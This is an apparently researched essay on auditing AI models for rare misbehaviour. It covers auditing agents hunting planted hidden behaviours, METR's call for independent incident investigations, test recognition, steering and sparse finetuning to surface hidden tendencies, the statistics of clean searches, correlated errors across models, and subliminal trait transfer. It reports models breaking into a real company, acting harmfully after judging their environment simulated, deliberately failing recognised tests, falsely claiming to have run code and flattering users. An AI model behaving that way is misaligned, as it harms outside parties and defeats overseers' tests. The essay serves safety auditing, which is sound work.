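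The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Share of attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
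| Conversation and a tool that pushes the model's internal calculations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a helper model that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Even the best tool missed the behaviour in 42% of attempts. That figure also doesn't account for false findings, because an attempt with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. Somebody investigating a real model would have to follow up all ten, and some of the wrong ones might look as convincing as Ramsland's claims about Antrim County.

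Petri's summaries helped the agent identify one behavior but made it worse at identifying another. With the summaries, it identified a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. But it identified the withholding of information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 without the summaries. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents with the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and that half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The extra evidence narrowed their search, which an investigator could avoid by having one agent work with the summaries and another without them, then combining their findings.

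Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the test models. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a real model with an accidental fault, so these percentages don't reliably estimate how much a real audit would find. The researchers planted each behaviour with a small amount of extra training, which may make it easier to detect. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might do better.

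AI investigators can also make claims that are too broad. In a sample report published by Anthropic, an auditing agent attributes a model's behaviour to fabricated training material "across virtually all areas of human knowledge". A person should check a claim that broad against the training data before accepting it.

### METR's proposal for investigating misbehaviour

On 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious cases, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, an investigation should establish how far the misbehaviour went and what in training or use produced it. This includes finding out whether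 the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

For this, METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview staff;
- have AI classifiers search the training data for similar incidents;
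- in the most thorough investigations, remove suspect data and train the model again.

At OpenAI, METR was able to describe the attack in detail. But it could not run the model behind most of the attack, so it could not test where else the same behaviour would appear.

Interviews deserve more attention than they usually get. METR learned about the earlier message boards by talking to OpenAI's researchers. Testing could have taken weeks to reveal that habit, and only if somebody had thought to test for it.

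Searching the training data shows how often similar behaviour occurred there, as in Anthropic's search of Mythos 5's training. But a pattern in the data may not cause the model's later behaviour. Retraining is a stronger test. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, used it to investigate a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data. The behaviour emerged in a stage of training that used pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

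Goodfire ranked the pairs by how much they seemed to contribute to the behaviour. In one test it removed the top 30,000, and in another it swapped which answer was marked as better. It then repeated that stage of training from the same starting point and measured the model's harmful responses to 120 new prompts. For comparison, it repeated the training with the data unchanged.

If removing the data removes the behaviour, an investigator has good reason to test every other version trained on that data. If the behaviour remains, either the cause lies elsewhere or the investigator missed some of the relevant data. Goodfire repeated only one late stage of training, which takes much less computation than training a model from the beginning. A developer may have to repeat much more of the training if the behaviour arose early.

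METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but says a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. Starting with the narrower investigation is reasonable as long as the full one still follows.

### When a model recognises a test

The most serious objection to this testing is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave. A model that recognises the second kind may behave well during the test, so the investigator finds nothing.

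Recognising a test can also cause a model to fail it. The post on misalignment warning shots describes Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular bad action and took that action on purpose. Another study it cites found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its surroundings as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. A model that fails a test may therefore not fail the same way in ordinary use.

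A model may recognise its situation and carry on anyway. In Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 transcript, stronger signs that the target was real changed what the model wrote but hardly changed how often it went ahead. For that model and transcript, making a test look somewhat more realistic would have made little difference to the result. Other models may respond quite differently, so investigators have to measure both what a model concludes about its surroundings and what it then does.

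Investigators can make a test harder for a model to recognize by building it from real work. If an investigator restarts the model partway through a genuine transcript, everything it has read up to that point is authentic. This requires copies of the files as they were at the time, and outside websites may have changed since. An AI model can imitate the websites' responses, but a poor imitation may reveal that the situation is a test. To check, the investigator could show separate copies of the tested model a mixture of original and imitated transcripts and ask which are which. If the copies do little better than guessing, it is less likely that the model behaved well because it recognized the test.

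Researchers can also change a model's internal calculations while it runs, which is called steering. They compare the calculations on two contrasting sets of prompts, then add the difference. Hua and colleagues (2025) used steering to make a model that recognised tests act as if it were in real use. But models under the influence of the honesty tool in AuditBench often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. The investigator should therefore treat a failure that appears only under steering as a lead, and try to reproduce it without steering.

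*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that does not depend on finding the right prompt. The investigator trains a copy of the model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour, but lets the training change only a small random share of the parameters it would normally adjust. A small change should be enough to bring out a tendency the model already has, whereas learning it from scratch takes a larger one.

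The researchers tested five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers. Ten prompting methods could not distinguish these models from harmless ones. When the researchers trained 5% of the parameters, each model with a hidden behaviour displayed it more strongly than its harmless counterpart did.

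The method also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's false claims to have run code. With 5% of the numbers free to change, the model reached 64% of the score it reached with all of them free. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. This matched the findings of the much larger search by Chowdhury and colleagues.

An investigator using this method may not know what triggers the behaviour, but still has to guess what the behaviour is. The share of numbers also has to be right. If it is too low, the model learns nothing, and if it is too high, every model learns the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method is promising mainly because its mistakes are likely to differ from those of prompting, so agreement between the two would be stronger evidence than another round of prompts.

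None of these methods proves that a failure found in a test also happens in real use. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) raises this problem about tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend, and proposes looking for real cases in public sources. Investigators with access to a developer's transcripts can also search them again for the specific behaviour that the tests revealed.

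## What a clean search shows when failures are rare

A search may find nothing because there were no failures to find, because it was too small, or because it missed failures that were there. When failures are rare, a search has to be very large before an investigator can tell which.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose each run of a system fails with probability p, regardless of whether other runs fail. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

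In its first search, Anthropic found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 fresh runs would include a failure only about 4% of the time. An investigator who initially gave this fault a 50% chance of being present should still give it a 49% chance after 1,000 clean runs. The investigator would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

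Investigators who find no failures still want to know how high the failure rate could be. The usual answer is the rate at which a search would have only a 5% chance of finding no failures. If n is the number of cases checked and p is the failure rate, then (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

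After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or about 1 in 333. That is 70 times the rate in Anthropic's search, so 1,000 clean runs can rule out a common failure but provide almost no evidence about one as rare as Anthropic's. The bound means that a clean result would have been unlikely if the true rate were higher, not that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is lower.

### When runs are not independent

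Four of Anthropic's six runs came from one evaluation, the one whose fictional company had the same name as a real company. An agent in that environment could easily fail again in the same way, whereas an agent in a properly sealed environment could not have reached a real company, so the figure of 1 in 23,500 is an average over environments with very different risks.

This affects how an investigator should allocate a limited number of test runs. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 141,006 runs were spread evenly over 1,000 environments and that all six failures came from three of them. The failure rate is then about 1.4% in those three and zero elsewhere. Running every environment 70 times gives about a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Running 100 randomly chosen environments 700 times each takes the same 70,000 runs but gives only about a 27% chance, because most such selections include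 none of the three.

The second investigator should divide 3 by the 100 environments rather than the 70,000 runs, because the 700 runs in each environment mostly repeat the same information. The rule of three then allows for a fault in up to 3% of environments. Even this may be too optimistic. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments from one partner, so 100 clean environments from other suppliers would be weak evidence about that partner's environments.

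### Allowing for failures the search misses

So far the calculation assumes that an investigator recognises every failure. If the search catches only a fraction r of failures (its recall), it reports a failure in a share p × r of runs, and the upper bound becomes about 3/(nr). If a search of 141,006 runs with 50% recall had found nothing, the bound would have been 6 in 141,006, so the clean result could not have ruled out the rate that Anthropic found.

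This bound describes how often the system fails, which matters for future use. An investigator may instead want to know how many failures could still be in the archive. If there are k failures and the search has an independent chance r of finding each one, it misses all of them with probability (1 − r)^k. With a recall of 50%, a search would miss all of them about 6% of the time if there were four and about 3% of the time if there were five, so four could plausibly remain after a clean search. With a recall of 80%, it would miss two failures only 4% of the time.

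Investigators can measure recall by planting transcripts of known failures in the archive without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the search finds 40 of 50, its recall is about 80%, but with so few cases the true figure could be from 66% to 90%. A careful investigator would use 66% in the bound. The rule of three also applies to misses, so a search that finds all 20 planted failures may still miss up to about 15% of real ones. To support a claim of 99% recall, the search would have to find all of about 300 planted failures.

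By this standard, finding the four known incidents again was weak evidence that Anthropic's wider search was thorough. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty.

Planted cases have to resemble failures that investigators haven't thought of, which makes them hard to design. They also can't show that a search left out records, as Anthropic's July search did, because investigators plant the cases in the archive that the search covers.

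### Comparing two searches

Two separate searches of the same material can give an estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 failures and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12 failures, so its recall was about 50%. If the 10 it found are half of the total, there are about 20. The teams found 16 different failures between them, which leaves about 4 unseen. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

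The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. With 4 failures in common instead of 6, the estimate would be 30 failures in all, 12 of them unseen. With 8 in common, it would be 15 in all, 1 of them unseen.

Shared blind spots are a worse problem because they make the estimate too low, and reviewers can't detect the error from their counts. Suppose there are 40 failures, but in 20 of them the agent's chain of thought repeatedly claims that everything is simulated, and both reviewers believe it and miss those failures. One reviewer could still find 12 of the other 20 and the second could find 10, with 6 in common. They would conclude that only 4 failures remained, when there were actually 24.

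Milder versions of this are probably common, since two reviewers tend to notice the same obvious failures and overlook the same subtle ones. Their lists then overlap more, and the estimated total is too low. Two copies of one AI model, or two models with similar training, are therefore a poor pair of reviewers. A better pair would be one team that reads transcripts and another that starts from outside network logs, provided that both cover the same runs. If they cover different runs, the lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

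### Looking where failures are more likely

An investigator can try to provoke a rare failure instead of waiting for it to occur by chance. The overall failure rate is the share of runs in which a risky situation arises, multiplied by the chance of failure in that situation, so a failure may be rare only because the situation is rare.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, a misconfigured exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. A 96% chance of seeing the failure takes two runs at the 80% rate and nine at the 30% rate, far fewer than the 70,000 needed for random testing.

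These percentages don't show how often the models would fail in ordinary work, because that depends on how often such a situation comes up. Anthropic is also cautious about the percentages because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

With importance sampling, a tester can still estimate the overall failure rate by making the risky situation more common in testing and then correcting for the change. Suppose the situation arises in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary runs, and the tester makes it arise in 500 of 1,000 test runs. It is now 500 times as common, so each failure in it counts as 1/500 of a failure. If the tests produce 20 such failures, the estimated rate is (20/1,000) × (1/500), or 1 in 25,000. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary runs would probably produce no failures.

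The method's weakness is that it depends on the figure of 1 in 1,000. If the situation is really ten times as common, so are the failures. An investigator might estimate this figure from a random sample of transcripts, since the situation is more common than the failures and so much easier to find. The method also gives no information about situations the tester didn't include. Investigators who search the riskiest records most closely should therefore reserve some effort for a random sample of the rest, and report the two results separately.

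### Forecasting from near misses

Rare failures matter most in systems with many users. A million clean tests put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 in a million. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at a larger scale than they could test.

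Their method uses the fact that a model can give a harmless answer to a request even when it had some chance of giving a harmful one. If the model would give a harmful answer once in 500 attempts, a tester who asks once will almost certainly see nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a harmful answer, here 1 in 500, the request's elicitation probability. They measure it either by asking many times or, for one particular harmful text, by calculating the probability that the model produces that text.

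The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each request in a sample of, say, 1,000, and keep the ten highest.
2. Convert each into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line.
3. Extend the line to estimate how dangerous the worst request in 100,000 would be.

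The researchers tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this method produced them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

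Jones and colleagues also tested whether different system instructions would lead a model to choose answers in which it sought power or avoided shutdown. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no instructions in the sample made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when an investigator would need a forecast.

Tiny risks can also add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

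The method assumes that future requests resemble the sample, which is doubtful if attackers change their approach or users find new uses for the model. The line is fitted to only ten points, so another sample might give a different forecast. The researchers never checked a forecast at more than 1,000 times the size of its sample, although they expect the method to work at larger scales.

An investigator could use this method for a failure like the invented refund rule in the earlier shop example, since generating a reply hundreds of times takes little computation. It would be much harder to apply to Anthropic's break-ins, where individual runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as one way to reduce the computation needed.

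### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 suddenly pitched nose down, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years, and its *In-flight upset* (2011) describes two separate faults.

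The aircraft had three units that measured its speed, altitude and angle to the oncoming air. One of them began sending brief, very wrong values, apparently because it labelled one measurement as another. The flight control computers normally ignored such a spike by using a stored value for 1.2 seconds. Their software could not handle a second spike that arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, so it responded to the false angle by pushing the nose down.

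The same unit had failed this way on the same aircraft in September 2006, but without a sudden descent. Mechanics tested it, found no fault and returned the aircraft to service. In December 2008 a different unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way.

Airbus then searched a database of the fault messages that aircraft report after each flight. It looked for flights with both GPS and ice-protection faults, because the two systems had little in common except that they used data from the measuring units. Searching for faults in the units alone would have produced too many results to check. The database covered 248 of the 397 long-range Airbus aircraft with this model of unit. The search found one more candidate, which turned out to be an ordinary hardware fault. Searches of smaller Airbus aircraft with the same model of unit, and of long-range aircraft with another model of unit, found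 no related events.

That left three known events in more than 128 million hours of operation, or about one in 43 million hours. As with Anthropic's runs, the failures were clustered, with two of the three involving the same unit. More than 8,000 of these units were in service, and if each had been equally likely to fail, the chance of such a repeat was about 1 in 2,700. ATSB concluded that the unit probably had a slight hardware weakness that few others shared, so the average greatly understated the risk of flying with that unit.

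There could also have been more than three events. The database left out more than a third of the relevant aircraft, and Airbus built its search around the messages from known events, so it could have missed an event that produced different messages. The unit's manufacturer normally learned of a problem only if an airline sent the unit back. For many of the 128 million hours of operation, nobody was in a position to recognise this fault.

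Investigators never established what triggered it. They considered software errors, damaged components, heat, vibration and radio interference, and found each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip, but there was not enough evidence to judge. The ATSB received expert advice to test the two units in a broad beam of neutrons, but both manufacturers thought this was not worthwhile, partly because a more common failure might stop a unit before the rare one appeared.

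The ATSB made no formal recommendation about the fault because the manufacturers were already acting. Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews how to switch off a faulty unit. In the December event, the crew did so within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus later redesigned the flight control software to tolerate such spikes and reviewed similar software on other aircraft. The ATSB notes that the unit's manufacturer had little scope to redesign it without knowing how the fault arose, but the manufacturer improved the built-in tests to make them more likely to detect a recurrence. Qantas also began recording more of the unit's data.

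This was a good response to an unexplained fault. The manufacturers could not show that the unit would never fail again, so they made the failure much less dangerous. An AI developer that can't find the cause of a rare failure can do the same by limiting what the agent can access and recording enough to explain the next failure.

### Rates too low to prove by testing

Some systems must fail so rarely that no practical amount of clean testing could show they meet the requirement. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software that may have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, one copy would fail about once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on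 average.

The two NASA researchers also considered repairing faults as tests reveal them and extrapolating the improvement. They applied this to data from six experimental programs. In one, programmers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years. The faults that remain late in the process are those that rarely cause failures. Each repair also creates a new version of the program, and clean runs of earlier versions are only indirect evidence about the new one.

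Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough to meet the same target. An AI system that makes a few important decisions a month might come close to this case, as long as the tests resemble the real decisions. A chatbot that receives a billion requests a day is at the opposite extreme.

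They claimed only that testing can't prove such software safe enough, not that it is unsafe. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest".

### When to stop and what to report

Before they see any results, investigators should write down a stopping rule that states:

- what counts as a failure;
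- which runs, versions, environments and dates the search covers;
- the highest failure rate that would be acceptable;
- the lowest acceptable recall on planted cases;
- what the investigators will do if they find another failure.

An investigator can easily keep testing until the results look good. Suppose a system fails on average once in 1,000 runs and the investigator tests it in batches of 1,000. About 37% of batches will have no failures, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the first five will be clean. Reporting only a clean batch makes the system look safer than it is.

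The investigator has to count all the runs, including those with failures. One failure raises the upper bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so the investigator needs nearly 60% more runs to reach the original target. If the new failure shows that the investigator was searching in the wrong places, they should widen the search before adding more runs of the same kind.

The acceptable rate should depend on how much harm a failure could do. Aviation regulators already set limits this way, with a stricter limit for catastrophic failures than for hazardous ones. The ATSB judged the software weakness behind Flight 72 "hazardous" but very unlikely to cause anything worse, so one such event in 28 million flight hours fell within the limit for hazardous failures. The rates in this table are only illustrations for AI systems, and the last column assumes independent runs and 80% recall.

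| Failure | Highest acceptable rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a refund rule | 1 in 100 | 375 |
| Submits a false form to a real organisation | 1 in 10,000 | 37,500 |
| Breaks into a real company | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.75 million |

Few investigators could carry out 3.75 million long agent runs, so for the most serious failures the rule should also require protection that still works if the model fails, such as a network connection that someone has tested and found closed. If time or money runs out before the search meets the rule, investigators should publish what they have and say the search is unfinished.

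A report on a search that found nothing should give readers enough information to judge how much that result means. For example, investigators might report that they searched 60,000 transcripts from March to August, caught 40 of 50 planted failures, and found no real ones. Using a cautious recall of 66%, they could add that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 13,000 if the runs were independent. They could then list the environments and versions they did not search.

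The claim should also be no broader than the search, as when Anthropic ruled out only other cases "of similar or worse severity".

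## Failures shared across versions and developers

When one version of an AI system fails, an investigator has to decide which other versions to search and which other developers to warn. A failure with a common cause can affect many systems besides the one where it was found. Anyone who clears a system because a second one gave the same answer may therefore be wrong, since both may contain the same mistake.

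### Where a shared failure can come from

AI systems can share a failure through at least six sources: base models, training data, reward environments, graders, harnesses and outside suppliers. A base model is the general-purpose model that a developer trains further to produce particular versions. A reward environment is a practice task in which a model earns a score during training. A grader is the person, program or AI model that awards scores in training or in tests.

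| Shared source | What it can pass on | Which other systems to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Faults that were there before the later training | Every version built on that base, including other companies' versions if they could obtain it |
| Training data | Errors and habits in the data | Every model trained on the data, or on text that a faulty model wrote |
| Reward environment | Unintended ways of earning a high score | Every model trained in it, and checkpoints from before and after its introduction |
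| Harness | Wrong settings, broken tools, misleading instructions | Every model that ran in it, however it was trained |
| Grader | The grader's own mistakes | Every model it scored in training, and every test it marked |
| Supplier | Defects in its products and gaps in its checks | All its customers, and its other products |

If the source of the failure is still unknown, the investigator can swap the model and the harness separately. Suppose model A fails in 24 of 200 runs in its usual harness. If A fails about as often in a different harness, while model B almost never fails in the usual one, the fault is probably in A. If both models fail in the usual harness and neither fails in the other, the fault is probably in the usual harness.

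Swapping one component to find the cause of a failure can mislead when the failure depends on two components together. Anthropic's break-ins required both an open internet connection and a model that would attack what it found there. An investigator who replaced the model and saw no break-in would be wrong to conclude that the environment was sound.

### Programs that people wrote separately

Engineers have long tried to guard against software faults by using several versions of a program. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority's answer. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and fail independently, both will fail on only one input in a million.

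*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a reference program.

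Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 tests. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so programmers being in the same class does not explain them.

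Some programmers made the same mistake, but their programs did not fail equally often. They checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but overlooked one of the two angles at which this happens. This caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which was not precise enough. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight tests made more than one of them fail. An investigator who looks only for systems that fail on the same inputs would miss much of what these programs had in common, so it is worth comparing the mistakes too.

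The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. A repeat of the experiment is better evidence than either side's arguments. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the same specification to AI agents and using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests.

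This time 27 programs never failed, but at least two of the others failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They needed the smallest circle containing three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in programs from different tools and in different languages.

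Majority voting still reduced failures. Groups of three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single programs' failures. The other programs averaged about 173.

### The chance that two versions fail together

Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their developers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee quantified this effect in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985).

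Imagine all the versions that developers might write for one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those versions that fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee call this the intensity of coincident errors, but it is easier to think of it as the input's difficulty. If someone picks two versions at random, each fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that users send gives the overall chance that both fail:

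P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The usual estimate, which assumes that failures are independent, is the square of the average. Because the variance is never negative, this estimate is never too high in this model. It is correct only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult.

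Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. On average, a version then fails on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%, of inputs. If failures were independent, the chance that two versions both fail on an input would be 0.005², or 0.000025. The actual chance is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, which is a hundred times as high. Among a million inputs, two versions would fail together on about 2,500 rather than 25. If one version fails on an input, there is a 50% chance that the other fails on it too.

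Adding a third version and taking a majority vote would not help in this example. On a difficult input, the chance that at least two of three versions fail is 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³, which is 0.5. The majority is therefore wrong on 0.5% of all inputs, the same as one version alone. If each version had a 60% chance of failing on a difficult input, the majority would be wrong on about 65% of difficult inputs, so voting would be less reliable than using one version.

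Agreement between versions is weak evidence that their answer is correct. They will agree on easy inputs, where nobody needed the check, and may well agree on difficult ones because they all make the same mistake. Disagreement is more useful because, if there is only one right answer, at least one version must be wrong.

The formula assumes that the versions are chosen independently from the whole population. Two AI models built on the same base do not meet this condition, so they may fail together even more often than the formula predicts. Littlewood and Miller later extended the analysis to versions made by different methods, replacing the variance with the covariance, which measures whether inputs that are difficult for one method are also difficult for the other. When the covariance is negative, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.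 When an investigator chooses a second system as a check, having different weaknesses therefore matters more than coming from a different company.

Proving that two systems fail independently is hard. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare.

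### Errors that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. One set of 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

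Models from the same company or with the same architecture (the basic design of the network) agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. An investigator who found a fault in one of them should test the other straight away and ask both companies what the models have in common.

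The comparison with random choice exaggerates the similarity, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusts for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, a typical pair still agreed more than chance would explain, although the excess was only about 14% of the maximum possible. This estimate is more cautious than Kim and colleagues' headline figure, but it still rules out treating two models as independent.

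Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to find pairs of models that fail more independently. They compressed the models' answers to open-ended questions to measure how many patterns of wording two models shared. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar wording and 0.086 among those with the least similar. Comparing the meanings of the answers did not separate the pairs this way. An investigator could use the compression test to shortlist candidates for a second reviewer, but should still check the choice with planted failures, because the test predicts only part of the difference between pairs.

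Better models may not solve the problem of shared failures. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from two accurate models. These models are now old, and the study did not establish why the trend occurs.

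The same study had nine models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues found that graders also overrated models weaker than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. If a developer used one grader for several models, an investigator should have people or a dissimilar model re-mark a sample of each model's graded answers.

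In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The researchers suggest overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible reasons. But some correlation would occur even without any fault, because if three sensible forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error.

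A shared mistake is easier to recognize when the correct answer was already available. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI safety in different cultures, showed three leading models a picture of camphor cubes and asked in Tamil whether the cubes were edible. All three mistook the camphor, which is poisonous, for sugar. The researchers suspect a gap in the models' training data. If that is right, an investigator should test every available model on other household poisons that look like food and are common outside Western countries.

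Using different models is still better than using one model several times. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), all twelve models tested gained more from voting with other models than with more copies of themselves. Changing the programming language or the instructions made little difference. But the best mixture of models was no more reliable than the best single model, so an investigator with one very good reviewer should not replace it with a group of weaker ones.

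### Traits that pass between models

Developers often train one model on text written by another, and faults can spread this way even if the text looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called one form of this "subliminal learning". They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often came to prefer the same animal, although the lists contained no mention of it.

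Cloud and colleagues found this only when the teacher and student had the same base model. Later experiments suggest that a common base makes the effect much stronger but is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models that differed in known ways. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and measured how much more likely those students had become to name it.

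| How the student differed from the teacher | Students that beat every comparison student | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting numbers, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting numbers, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting numbers and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

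Models can pass on useful skills as well as odd preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), student models got better at counting letters by learning from a teacher model's answers to ordinary instructions. In one experiment, accuracy rose from about 27% to 59.8%. A Nemotron student did not improve with a Qwen teacher, which has a different base model, although it could learn the skill when trained on it directly.

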